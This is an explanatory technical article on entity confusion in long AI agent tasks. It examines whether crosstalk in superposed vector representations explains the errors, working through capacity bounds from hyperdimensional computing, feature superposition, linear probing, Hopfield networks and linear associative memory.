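# Capacity limits of superposed representations and entity confusion in long AI tasks

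## The question and the ideas it rests on

Entity confusion is an error in which a language model attaches a fact to the wrong person, file or variable. For example, an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and calls outside tools such as a customer database) might handle several customers' orders in one session. Ann lives at 14 Elm Street and Pete at 9 Oak Road. Thirty steps in, the agent books a courier for Pete's parcel and enters 14 Elm Street. It used the right tool and had both addresses in its text, but it paired Pete with Ann's address.

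Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, call this pattern "right tool, wrong target" and point out that tests that check only the choice of tool miss it. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, found a similar failure in shopping and customer-service agents, which they call cross-entity misattribution. The agent settles on one product or account, but its final answer gives a value that it observed for a different one. This can happen in a task that counts as solved. Both patterns are failures of binding, the linking of an entity to its attribute.

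One explanation starts from superposition, a way for a neural network to hold several items at once by adding their vectors (lists of numbers) into a single vector. Reading one item out of the sum also picks up a little of every other item, and this unwanted part is called crosstalk. Crosstalk grows with the load K, the number of items or bindings held at once, until some wrong item resembles the retrieved signal more than the right one does. The store has then passed its capacity, the largest number of items it can return at a stated accuracy. Under the crosstalk hypothesis, Pete's parcel went to Elm Street because the model held too many customers at once and retrieving Pete's address also picked up Ann's. The arithmetic is sound and decades old, but it is much less certain that it describes what goes wrong inside a language model.

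### Vectors, sums and crosstalk

The dimension of a vector is the number of entries in its list. The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their entries position by position and adding up the products. Dividing the dot product by both vectors' magnitudes gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

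A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all exactly orthogonal, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d, as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) explains. If two lists of d entries are filled with +1 and −1 by coin toss, their agreements and disagreements almost cancel. The cosine between them typically lies within about 1/√d of zero, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. Hyperdimensional computing, the field the survey covers, gives each symbol a random vector of this kind and computes with sums and products.

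Suppose s = a + b + c. To test whether a is in the sum, take the dot product:

s · a = a · a + b · a + c · a

The first term is the signal and the other two are crosstalk, which is small but not zero when the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The sum also becomes less similar to each of its members as more vectors are added. For K orthogonal vectors of equal length, the cosine between the sum and any one of them is 1/√K, or 0.5 for four vectors and 0.1 for a hundred.

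A bare sum cannot hold pairings at all. Ann + Elm + Pete + Oak gives the same vector whether Ann lives on Elm Street or on Oak Road, a loss that the field calls the superposition catastrophe. The remedy is to combine each name with its address before adding. With lists of +1 and −1, multiplication position by position (written ∘) will do, because any such vector multiplied by itself gives all ones and drops out. To look up Ann's address in the sum of two bound pairs, multiply by Ann again:

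Ann ∘ (Ann ∘ Elm + Pete ∘ Oak) = Elm + (Ann ∘ Pete ∘ Oak)

The result is Elm plus a noise term. A clean-up step compares it with the codebook, the list of all possible address vectors, and picks the nearest. If the vectors for the two keys, Ann and Pete, are unrelated, the noise doesn't favour any address, and an error could return any address in the codebook, including one that nobody in the session has. If the two vectors are similar, Ann ∘ Pete contains more +1s than −1s, so the noise resembles Oak and an error is more likely to return Pete's address.

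### Inside a language model

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of that starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but space is still scarce. By the paper's count, the layers in the first half of a 50-layer model contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

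Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and a head at the current token scores every token up to that point. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors (the information it can copy from each token) and adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's residual stream. A head that puts a weight of 0.95 on Pete's address and 0.05 on Ann's retrieves mostly Oak Road and a little of Elm Street.

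To find out what a residual stream contains, researchers often train a linear probe. This is a classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products, and uses the sum to predict a property, such as which customer the sentence is about. When a probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes information about entities that a probe can extract but that plays no part in the model's answers to plain factual questions.

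A failed linear probe does not prove that a property is missing from a representation either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which two on-off properties share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If the two rarely occur together, a rule that reads positive h as the first property and negative h as the second recovers both almost perfectly, yet no linear readout explains more than half of the variance of either.

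### Four places where items can add up

In the simplest case, one activation vector carries several items, as when the residual stream at a single token holds facts about two customers. Bogdan and Lindsey found vectors that carry both the current entity and the previous one, in largely orthogonal parts. All the items in a vector must share its fixed number of dimensions.

A memory matrix stores pairs. Each pair consists of a key k, here the customer's name, and a value v, the address, and the matrix M adds up their outer products, M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, where an outer product is the grid of all products between the numbers in v and the numbers in k. Multiplying M by Ann's key, at unit length, gives

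M k₁ = v₁ + (k₂ · k₁) v₂ + (k₃ · k₁) v₃ + …

Here the crosstalk is a mix of the other customers' actual addresses, each weighted by how much that customer's key overlaps with Ann's. To save memory, linear-attention models keep a matrix of this sort instead of the stored tokens, and the matrix stays the same size however long the text grows.

Ordinary attention also outputs a weighted sum of values, but the weights come from the softmax instead of the raw overlaps between keys. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a competitor that scores only somewhat lower than the target receives far less weight. Each head also computes a new sum at every token, so the model never has to fit all the customers into one sum, only the information the current step needs.

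*Toy Models of Superposition*, the 2022 paper that gave the word its current sense in research on neural networks, uses "superposition" for networks that represent more features (concepts such as "is in French") than they have dimensions. This feature superposition is a property of the trained weights, so it exists before the model reads anything about Ann or Pete. It matters here because concepts that share dimensions interfere with one another when they are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane. If one is active, a simple nonlinear readout recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero, and no readout can distinguish that state from one in which no feature is active.

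The word "capacity" also has no fixed meaning. Within feature superposition alone, Shi and colleagues list seven quantities called capacity, including the overlap between directions, the width that a linear readout needs and the number of functions that a layer can compute. The size of a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of how many customers an agent can keep apart.

### Why a transformer need not share the limits of one vector

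A single summed vector must contain everything that anyone may ask about later, whereas a transformer keeps a separate vector for each earlier token as long as the text fits into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at once. Twice as many customers take up roughly twice as many tokens, and so twice as many vectors, and an attention head can still attend directly to the words "9 Oak Road". Gong (2026) concludes in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* that because the model loses nothing it has read, any limit must arise when it retrieves an earlier item and uses it to decide.

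This rules out the simplest version of the crosstalk hypothesis, in which the model stores its whole past in one vector, but leaves two other versions open. The answer still passes through the residual stream at the current token, where many heads in many layers add the information they retrieve. One head may put nearly all its weight on Oak Road while a dozen others add small amounts of information about Elm Street. The readout, the step that turns the retrieved information into an answer, then works on a mixture of the two.

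The model could also confuse entities because the link between an owner and an address is blurred. The words "9 Oak Road" do not contain Pete's name, so before any head can look up the address by its owner, an earlier layer has to write something about the owner, or about his place in the list, into the residual streams of the address tokens. Those streams also carry a lot of other information, and if the link were blurred, a later head would retrieve the wrong address even though both addresses were legible.

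### Rival explanations

Attention may land on the wrong item, which Gong calls the precision account. Softmax weights always add up to one, so competitors take weight from the target. If the right token's score exceeds every other score by 5, it receives 94 percent of the weight against ten competitors but only 13 percent against a thousand. The resulting average also contains crosstalk, so this account is easy to confuse with Gong's interference account. On the precision account the model fails to find Pete's address, whereas on the interference account it finds the address but content from the other customers corrupts the decision.

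Confusion could also come from how a model tracks order. According to earlier work that Bogdan and Lindsey cite, a model can mark both a name and its attribute as belonging to "the first entity" and match them by that mark. This works only while the marks are distinct. If the seventh and eighth customers in a list have almost the same mark, the model will swap them, however different their names and addresses are.

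Some of the decline in long tasks can be explained without a theory of memory. Let p be the per-step reliability, the probability that an agent carries out one step correctly given that the earlier steps were correct. If p stays the same, the chance of n correct steps in a row is pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, an agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time, even though the hundredth step is no harder than the first. Early mistakes can also carry over into later steps. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) therefore separates drift, in which the agent starts with the right account and later acts on another, from propagation, in which it picks the wrong account at the start and keeps using it. Propagation can produce a long run of wrong actions even when the agent's memory works perfectly. Only drift looks like crosstalk, and it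 also has other causes, such as a pronoun that the agent reinterprets at each step.

The needed information may also be missing. If the address book lists two people called Alex and the instruction is to "email Alex about the launch", the agent cannot tell which one the user meant, however large its memory. In a long session, the line that identified the customer may have dropped out of the context window. Zhu and colleagues describe a case with no second entity, in which the user asks for a certain feature and the agent reports, without evidence, that the chosen product has it. Counting every wrong attribute as a mix-up between entities therefore overestimates how often mix-ups happen.

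### What the crosstalk hypothesis predicts

The hypothesis is specific enough to test, though its predictions differ a good deal in how well they tell it apart from the rivals.

- Errors rise with the number of entities even when the text stays the same length. In ordinary use the two grow together, so a decline over a long session is weak evidence. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, separate them by design, with K pairs of names and tasks, then a block of D filler tokens, then a question about one pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the number of entities matters more than length for how models retrieve bound entities. Misplaced attention could produce the same pattern, since every added entity is another plausible place to look.

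- The model confuses similar items most. This follows from the overlap terms in the memory matrix. Faulty position signals would instead lead to swaps between neighbours in the list, whatever their content.

- Wrong answers come from the competitor that overlaps most with the target. This goes further than the point about similarity, because it names the error in advance. If Anna Berg and Anne Berg are both customers, Anna's parcel should go to Anne's address far more often than to Pete's, and hardly ever to an address that appears nowhere in the session. A guess under missing information should spread more evenly over the candidates that fit the request.

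- Wider models hold more, since chance overlap between random vectors shrinks as 1/√d. A clean test is hard to arrange. Wider models usually have more layers too, and often better training, and Ravulapalli and Chadha, who relate recall to total parameter count, say that their geometric comparisons do not establish a mechanism.

- Erasing the competitors' content inside the model, with its attention left alone, improves the answers. The accumulation of independent slips gives no reason to expect this, and neither does a missing fact. Misplaced attention does give one, because stray weight would then fetch less that could do harm. Gong's test for that reason compares two interventions on the same model: if crosstalk in the readout is to blame, erasing the competitors should help much more than sharpening attention on the target.

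## How many items one vector can hold

Testing the crosstalk hypothesis requires an estimate of how many items a vector can hold before crosstalk should start to cause errors. If a vector of a few thousand dimensions failed at three customers, nearly every long session would overload it, but crosstalk could hardly explain why an agent mixes up Ann and Pete if the limit were three thousand. Research on hyperdimensional computing puts the limit for random vectors between about five and a few hundred items, depending on what counts as success. Similarity between the items can lower it.

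### Bundling, binding and the codebook

In hyperdimensional computing, the superposition of items is called bundling. A bundle resembles each of its members, whereas binding two vectors produces one that resembles neither. Unbinding uses one of the two to recover the other, as in the lookup of Ann's address. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, also require that binding distribute over bundling, so that a ∘ (b + c) = a ∘ b + a ∘ c. A single multiplication by Ann's vector therefore unbinds her address from the whole sum of customers.

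Position-by-position multiplication is one of several ways to bind two vectors. *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel, 2020) describes eleven designs, some of which mix every entry of one vector with every entry of the other, shift one vector's entries by an amount that depends on the other, or multiply by a matrix. The outer product also binds vectors and allows exact recovery, but it turns two vectors of d numbers into a grid of d² numbers, and each further binding makes the result larger.

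A decoder, the procedure that recovers the items, can either accept every codebook vector that scores above a threshold or take the best match, as clean-up does.

### How crosstalk grows with the load

The bundle s is the sum of K vectors from a codebook of N vectors, each with d entries set to +1 or −1 by coin toss. The score of a member a is its dot product with s, which equals the signal a · a plus the overlaps with the other K − 1 members. The signal is exactly d, because every entry of a squares to 1. The overlap b · a with another member b is a sum of d products that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has mean 0 and variance d. The overlaps are independent, so their variances add, and a member scores d plus noise of variance (K − 1)d. A vector outside the bundle has K chance overlaps and no signal, so its score is noise of variance Kd.

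The signal stays at d while the typical size of the noise grows as √(Kd). The error rate depends only on their ratio, √(d/K), so doubling the number of stored items, K, increases errors as much as halving the dimension, d.

Now put the threshold halfway, at d/2. An outsider passes it by mistake if Kd fair coin tosses, counted as +1 and −1, add up to at least d/2. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, says that n such tosses reach a total of t with probability at most exp(−t²/2n). With n = Kd and t = d/2, the bound is

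exp(−(d/2)² / 2Kd) = exp(−d/8K)

The same bound covers a member that falls below the threshold. Reading out the whole bundle takes N comparisons, and the chance that at least one fails is no more than N times the bound for one. To keep the total error below δ, it is enough that N exp(−d/8K) ≤ δ, which gives

d ≥ 8K ln(N/δ)

Suppose d is 4,096, the codebook lists 1,000 addresses and the total error may be at most 0.01. The natural logarithm of 1,000/0.01 is 11.5, so each item needs 8 × 11.5 ≈ 92 dimensions, and the vector holds 44 items. The length of the codebook matters much less than the load. With a million addresses instead of a thousand, the vector still holds 27 items.

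Binding leaves this arithmetic almost unchanged, because after unbinding the other K − 1 pairs act as noise of the same size.

With only two items, the bound on a single comparison is exp(−256), which is effectively zero. If an agent confuses Ann with Pete when they are the only two customers in the session, chance overlap between two random vectors of this width cannot be the cause. Either many more than two items share the vector, or the vectors are not random.

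### What similarity does

Chance overlaps are as often negative as positive, so they partly cancel. Overlaps from real similarity tend to have the same sign and so add up in full.

Suppose the K stored items are mutually orthogonal and of unit length, and a unit vector x outside the bundle has a cosine of 0.2 with each of them. Every true member scores 1, and x scores 0.2K. With three items, x scores 0.6 and passes the halfway threshold. With five, it ties with the true members, and with more than five it scores higher than all of them. Adding dimensions doesn't change these scores as long as the cosines stay at 0.2. By comparison, two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/64. K such overlaps add up to about √K/64, which reaches 1 only at K = 4,096.

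Small overlaps can also add up to an error when the vector stores bound pairs. Suppose Anna lives in York, five other customers live in Leeds, and the vector for Anna's name has a cosine of 0.2 with the vector for each of their names. When the decoder unbinds with Anna's vector, York scores d. Each of the five other customers adds 0.2d to the score for Leeds, so Leeds also scores d and the decoder can't identify Anna's city. If the five lived in five different cities, each city would score only 0.2d and York would have the highest score by far, so overlaps do the most harm when they all add to the score of the same wrong answer.

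Uniform similarity across the whole codebook is much less harmful. If every vector has a cosine of 0.2 with every other, a member of a sum of K vectors scores 1 + 0.2(K − 1) and an outsider scores 0.2K, so the gap is 0.8 for any K. A decoder that ranks the candidates would still work, but a fixed threshold would fail because both scores rise with K.

Similar candidates are also harder to tell apart. Two vectors of +1s and −1s with a cosine of 0.8 agree in 90 percent of their positions. If "14 Elm Street" and "41 Elm Street" had such vectors, only one position in ten would help distinguish them, compared with one in two for unrelated addresses. For that decision, the superposed vector effectively has a fifth of its dimensions, so it can hold only a fifth as many items.

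### Proved bounds

Thomas and colleagues prove that d grows in proportion to K for a broad family of random codes. For codes with entries of +1 and −1, their error bound is 2N exp(−d/8K). The extra factor of two covers deviations in both directions and lowers the capacity in the example from 44 to 41.

This guarantee covers one set of items chosen without looking at the codebook. Someone who knows the codebook could choose K vectors that all overlap positively with the same outsider, like the five names that resemble Anna's. To cover every possible set, the proof limits the overlap of each pair. If every pair of vectors in the codebook has a cosine below 1/(2K), any K overlaps add up to less than 1/2. The largest cosine in a random codebook is on the order of √(ln N / d), so d has to grow with K² ln N instead of K ln N. In the running example, this bound guarantees only 5 items.

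Noise from other sources also reduces this margin. Thomas and colleagues show that decoding succeeds as long as this noise, measured relative to the signal, plus K times the largest cosine stays below 1/2. A residual stream carries a lot of information besides the customers in the current session, and all of that other information adds to the noise.

Many designs round each entry of the bundle back to +1 or −1 to save memory. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) analyse how this affects capacity in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. Each rounded entry matches the corresponding entry of a given member with probability 1/2 plus a term of order 1/√K. Over d positions, this excess adds up to a signal of order d/√K, against noise of about √d. The signal-to-noise ratio is again √(d/K), up to a constant, so the required dimension still grows as K times a logarithm. They prove the same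 rate for bundles of key-value pairs.

Rounding after every addition is far worse than rounding once at the end. Clarkson and colleagues show that after K items have been added this way, each entry of the store agrees with the first item's entry with probability 1/2 + 1/2^K. After ten items in 4,096 dimensions, the first item scores about 8 against noise of 64, compared with a score of about 1,000 if the store is rounded only at the end. The latest item still agrees in three positions out of four, so the store loses its oldest items first, unlike a plain sum, which treats all items alike.

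Comparing two bundles also takes more dimensions than looking up one item. The dot product of two sessions' bundles counts the customers they have in common, but every item in one bundle can also overlap by chance with every item in the other. Two bundles of 20 produce up to 400 chance overlaps, compared with up to 20 when looking up one item in a single bundle. The dimension that Clarkson and colleagues prove sufficient for an exact count therefore grows with the product of the two bundle sizes.

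### Predicted and measured accuracy

These bounds give a load that is safe. A theory by Frady and others, which Kleyko and colleagues present in their survey, predicts the accuracy at any load. It treats the retrieval of one item as a contest. The score of the right vector follows a normal distribution (the "hit" distribution), the scores of the N − 1 wrong vectors follow another (the "reject" distribution), and retrieval succeeds if the hit beats every reject:

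p = ∫ h(x) · R(x)^(N−1) dx

Here h(x) is the density of the hit score at x, and R(x) is the probability that a single wrong vector scores below x. In the survey's simulations, with 256 dimensions and a codebook of 64, the predicted and measured curves nearly match for three designs.

For the running example, the hit distribution has mean d and variance (K − 1)d, and the reject distribution has mean 0 and variance Kd. The formula then predicts that a decoder retrieves a customer's address correctly 99.8 percent of the time with 100 customers in the bundle, about 89 percent with 200, about half the time with 400 and about one time in eight with 1,000. So if crosstalk between random vectors causes a model's errors, accuracy should fall smoothly as entities accumulate, rather than collapse suddenly.

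The capacity of the same vector therefore depends on the demand:

| What has to succeed | Items in 4,096 dimensions with a codebook of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Every possible set decodes without error (proved, 99 percent of codebooks) | 5 |
| One given set decodes without error (proved, 99 percent of codebooks) | 41 |
| One given set decodes without error (normal approximation, 99 percent) | about 56 |
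| A single best-match lookup is right 99 percent of the time | about 125 |
| A single best-match lookup is right half the time | about 400 |

Schlegel and colleagues measured capacity directly by bundling between 2 and 50 random vectors, drawn from codebooks of 1,000, in up to 1,156 dimensions. For each design they tested, they retrieved the vectors most similar to the bundle and recorded the smallest number of dimensions at which 99 percent of those vectors were correct. This number grew roughly linearly with the number of bundled items in every design. For a fixed bundle of ten, it grew only logarithmically with codebook size.

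Plain sums of +1 and −1 vectors needed 470 dimensions for 15 items, or 31 per item. This is a third of the 92 in the formula because the experiment allows one wrong item in a hundred, rather than one faulty bundle in a hundred, and ranks candidates instead of applying a fixed threshold. Schlegel and colleagues found that rounding raised the requirement to 790 dimensions, a factor of 1.7, which is close to the π/2 that a normal approximation gives. Vectors of phase angles needed only 330 dimensions, and sparse vectors, which are mostly zeros, needed 320. These figures are dimensions, not bits, and one phase angle may take more memory than one +1 or −1.

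In most designs, storing 15 bound pairs instead of 15 single vectors made little difference to the number of dimensions needed. Plain sums needed 490 dimensions for the pairs. The exception was a sparse design that binds by shifting whole vectors, which needed 320 dimensions for the single vectors and 570 for the pairs.

Some decoders can recover more from a vector than a best-match decoder can. In the running example, 125 addresses from a list of 1,000 carry about 10 bits each, or 0.3 bits per dimension in total. Kleyko and colleagues cite decoding methods that reach 1.2 and 1.4 bits per dimension. One way to do better is to subtract each item once the decoder identifies it, which removes that item's crosstalk from later comparisons. A bundle may therefore still contain all its items even when a simple decoder can't recover them.

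### Concepts in a trained network

Designers choose the codes in hyperdimensional computing, while a neural network learns its own. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* reported that small networks learn overlapping directions for rarely active features when trained to compress a list of them into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Two on-off features that share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, show why overlap can reduce error. The nonlinear decoder errs only when both features are active at once. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each is active with probability p, the total squared error is 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and treats the other as absent. With p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

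The number of concepts a layer can hold in this way again depends on the decoder. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, with each concept's strength as its weight. Linear accessibility means that each concept has a linear probe that recovers its strength from the activation to within a small error ε. Linear accessibility is the stronger condition and requires more dimensions.

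Suppose a layer represents N concepts, of which at most K are active on any one input. If any decoder is allowed, classical results on compressed sensing (recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a dimension on the order of K ln(N/K) is enough. If the decoder must consist of linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that a dimension on the order of K² ln N is enough and that one on the order of (K²/ln K) · ln(N/K) is necessary. Both guarantees cover every combination of K active concepts.

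The difference comes from the decoders. Basis pursuit, the decoder in the classical result, finds the concept strengths that reproduce the activation exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. It estimates all the strengths jointly and uses the fact that few concepts are active. A linear probe applies the same weights to every input, so it can't correct for the other active concepts.

The K² requirement also holds for cleverly chosen probes. Garg and colleagues arrange the overlaps between all probes and all concept directions in an N-by-N matrix. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own concept. The matrix has rank at most d, and a theorem by Alon implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal has a sizeable off-diagonal entry. The same is true of every large subset of the concepts. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that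 some probe has at least 2K sizeable overlaps with other concepts, of which at least K share a sign. An input that activates just K concepts with overlaps of the same sign changes that probe's output by more than ε. The result also holds for yes-or-no concepts read through a bias and an activation function, so an ordinary artificial neuron is subject to the same limit.

Linear reading takes far more dimensions when it has to work for every combination of active concepts than when the active concepts are a random draw. For every combination, with a million concepts, 20 of them active, and an allowed error of 1/2, the random construction behind the upper bound uses about 103,000 dimensions. The rule d ≥ 8K ln(N/δ), which covers a single input not chosen to cause trouble, gives about 2,900 for the same numbers of total and active concepts and a total error of 0.01.

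Garg and colleagues also distinguish a concept's direction in the activation from the probe that reads it, which can be a different vector. The directions for "cat" and "happy" can be nearly parallel, and a decoder can still separate them perfectly if the "cat" probe is orthogonal to the "happy" direction and the "happy" probe is orthogonal to the "cat" direction. In one of their constructions, all the concept directions are almost parallel because they share a large common component, which the probes do not pick up. The tie at five items in the earlier example assumes that the decoder compares the bundle with the items' own vectors. If directions and probes all have a length close to 1, each probe has to lie close to its own direction, and different concepts have to be nearly orthogonal. Separating similar directions thus takes longer vectors, and a longer probe also amplifies any other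 noise. A high cosine between two entities' vectors therefore suggests that a model may confuse them but does not prove that it will.

### What the word "capacity" counts

Results that appear to contradict each other often count different things, and the seven quantities that Shi and colleagues list make this plain. Two of them are the widths that Garg and colleagues compare, for linear probes and for sparse recovery. The others are these:

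- The ratio of features to dimensions. It counts directions and implies nothing about whether any decoder can recover them.
- The share of a dimension that each feature occupies, which is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all others and less for one that overlaps. The shares add up to at most the number of dimensions, however many features there are.
- The Welch bound, the smallest value that the largest overlap in a set of directions can have. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions it is about 0.016, as large as the typical overlap between two random vectors.
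- The number of distinguishable states. If each of 4,096 entries can take 16 distinguishable values, the vector can carry 16,384 bits, enough for some 1,600 addresses of 10 bits each. Without a limit on precision, there is no upper bound at all.
- The number of functions that a layer can compute from what it holds. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that for a certain family of on-off functions this number is at most of the order of d²/ln d, although merely representing N on-off features takes a dimension of the order of ln N.

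Computing with superposed concepts is thus harder than storing them, and an agent has to compute. To act on Pete's order, it may need to know whether "Pete" and "refund" are both present. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how many dimensions are needed to test pairs of features in this way. They store N on-off features with random directions, activate K at random, and test every pair to see whether both features are active. Each pair's probe is the sum of its two directions, so without noise the score is the number of active features in the pair (0, 1 or 2). Both features count as active if the score exceeds a threshold between 1 and 2.

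The dimension at which this starts to work is a multiple of K ln N, and the multiple depends on the definition of success:

| | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong answers goes to zero | 16 | 4 |
| The probability that all answers are right goes to one | 8 | 2 |

The rows differ because errors come in clusters. If the noise strongly favours one inactive feature, it can cause errors in many of the pairs that contain it. These rare clusters raise the average number of errors but barely change the chance of a reading with no errors. The columns differ because pairs with only one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so it helps to move the threshold towards 2, which gives the larger group more margin for noise.

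These constants apply in the limit where log K is negligible compared with log N. At more ordinary sizes, most of the eightfold spread disappears. For 20 active features out of a million, Li and colleagues' full formulas give about 5,400 and 4,700 dimensions with the threshold at 1.5, and about 3,400 and 3,200 with the best threshold. Published capacities can therefore differ by a factor of almost two without any mathematical disagreement.

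### Where real models depart from the theory

Most of the figures above depend on random codes, few active items and a decoder that knows the codebook. Language models don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Learned directions are not random. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examined 40 matrices of directions from trained models. Sixteen came from layers of a language model, and 24 came from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. Any given number of features and dimensions has a lowest possible average crosstalk under linear reading, which random codes practically reach. All 40 learned codes exceeded this floor, by 0.6 to 20 percent. Autoencoders trained the same way on a copy of a model with random weights stayed within 0.7 percent of it, so the excess comes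 from what the model has learned.

An average excess of 20 percent would change the capacities above only slightly. But the excess is unevenly spread over the features, so the worst case is more informative. Borobia and colleagues calculated the number of active features at which at least one feature becomes impossible to recover reliably with any linear rule. The learned codes reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random codes of the same shape.

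The training objective matters even more in their small test networks. Networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum crosstalk, while those trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, stayed at the minimum. So a layer's width alone does not determine how much it can hold.

A model can also do better than a random code. Forty-four random vectors in 4,096 dimensions overlap by chance, but the same space can hold 44 exactly orthogonal ones. A model that gave each new customer an unused orthogonal direction would have no crosstalk between customers until it ran out of dimensions. The formula d ≥ 8K ln(N/δ) applies to unoptimised codes and does not limit how much a trained code can hold.

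The assumption that few items are active is hard to check, because K includes everything active in the vector, not only the customers. Customers in one session also tend to live in the same region, buy from the same catalogue and complain about the same delays, so their overlaps are more likely to share a sign than if the items were drawn at random. This lowers the capacity in a real session from the favourable figures of 41 or 125 items towards the guaranteed 5, or below 5 if the similarities are strong.

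In a language model, only the output layer has a known codebook. It compares the final residual stream with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which works much like clean-up. An address such as "14 Elm Street" has no single entry in that codebook, and the earlier layers have no list of every possible customer against which to check a blurred vector. Researchers have no such list either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the features of a trained network are usually unknown. Any count of them therefore relies on estimated directions. In an experiment they cite, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

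## How many pairs an associative memory can hold

An agent that needs Pete's address has to look up a value by its key, so the capacity that matters for entity confusion is the number of key-value pairs a memory can hold. An associative memory returns the value stored with a key, or a complete pattern when given a damaged copy. Crosstalk limits its capacity, as it does for a sum of single items, but the limit depends on how the memory weights its contents. A plain sum of key-value products in a 128-by-128 matrix holds between a dozen and a few hundred pairs. Softmax attention with keys of the same width can pick out a target among millions of unrelated keys, but fifty keys similar to the target can take most of the attention weight away from it.

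### Hopfield's network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of d neurons, each in state +1 or −1, that repairs damaged patterns. To store K patterns, the network sets the connection between two neurons to the product of their states, summed over all K patterns and divided by d. To recall a pattern, it starts from the damaged copy and repeatedly sets each neuron to the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs until no neuron changes.

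Suppose the network starts in one of its stored patterns. The input to each neuron is the correct state, +1 or −1, plus crosstalk from the other K − 1 patterns. This crosstalk has a variance of about K/d. A neuron flips if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to the correct state and its magnitude is greater than 1. With 0.14 patterns per neuron, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of 0.37, and about 4 neurons in 1,000 flip.

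Those few errors add noise to every other neuron's input in the next round. The network still settles close to the stored pattern if the number of patterns is below a limit, but above that limit each round adds more errors until the network ends up far from the pattern it started in. Hopfield found a limit of about 0.15 patterns per neuron in simulations, and in 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated it as roughly 0.14, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. If every neuron has to be right, the limit for d neurons drops to about d/(2 ln d), or 72 patterns for the same 1,000.

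The collapse is sudden because the network feeds its output back in as input. A single lookup in a matrix or an attention head has no such loop, so its accuracy should decline gradually.

### A matrix of keys and values

The matrix M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … stores pairs the way Hopfield's network stores patterns. With K pairs stored, a lookup with Ann's key returns her address plus crosstalk from the other K − 1 addresses, each weighted by the overlap between its owner's key and hers.

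If the keys are random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, each squared overlap averages 1/d. If the values are also random and of length 1, the unwanted terms point in unrelated directions, and their squared lengths add up to (K − 1)/d on average. The signal has squared length 1, so the noise-to-signal ratio is about K/d. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives this result for Gaussian keys and values.

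The tolerable ratio depends on the next step. If a later layer uses the retrieved vector unchanged, the ratio has to stay well below 1. With d = 128, a common width for one attention head, the retrieved vector keeps a cosine of at least 0.95 with the true value only if the memory holds 14 pairs or fewer.

Picking the best match from a list of the stored values is much easier. The noise spreads over all the dimensions of the value, and only the part that points towards a wrong candidate does harm. This part has a typical size of √K/d, and the largest of K such random terms is about √(2 ln K) times bigger. Since the right value scores 1, lookups should start to fail when

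√(2K ln K)/d = 1, or d² = 2K ln K

*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate is exact in the limit of large d. If d² exceeds 2K ln K by any fixed percentage, some matrix gets every lookup right with probability approaching 1, but if d² falls short by a fixed percentage, no matrix does, even one built with full knowledge of the pairs.

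Capacity therefore grows in proportion to d for faithful reconstruction and almost in proportion to d² for picking the best match. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, measured both on random keys and values and found growth as d to the power 1.08 and 1.83. For d = 128, the formulas give these capacities:

| What the memory has to achieve | Pairs in a 128-by-128 matrix |
|---|---|
| Plain sum: retrieved vector has a cosine of 0.95 with the true value | 14 |
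| Plain sum: noise no stronger than the signal | about 128 |
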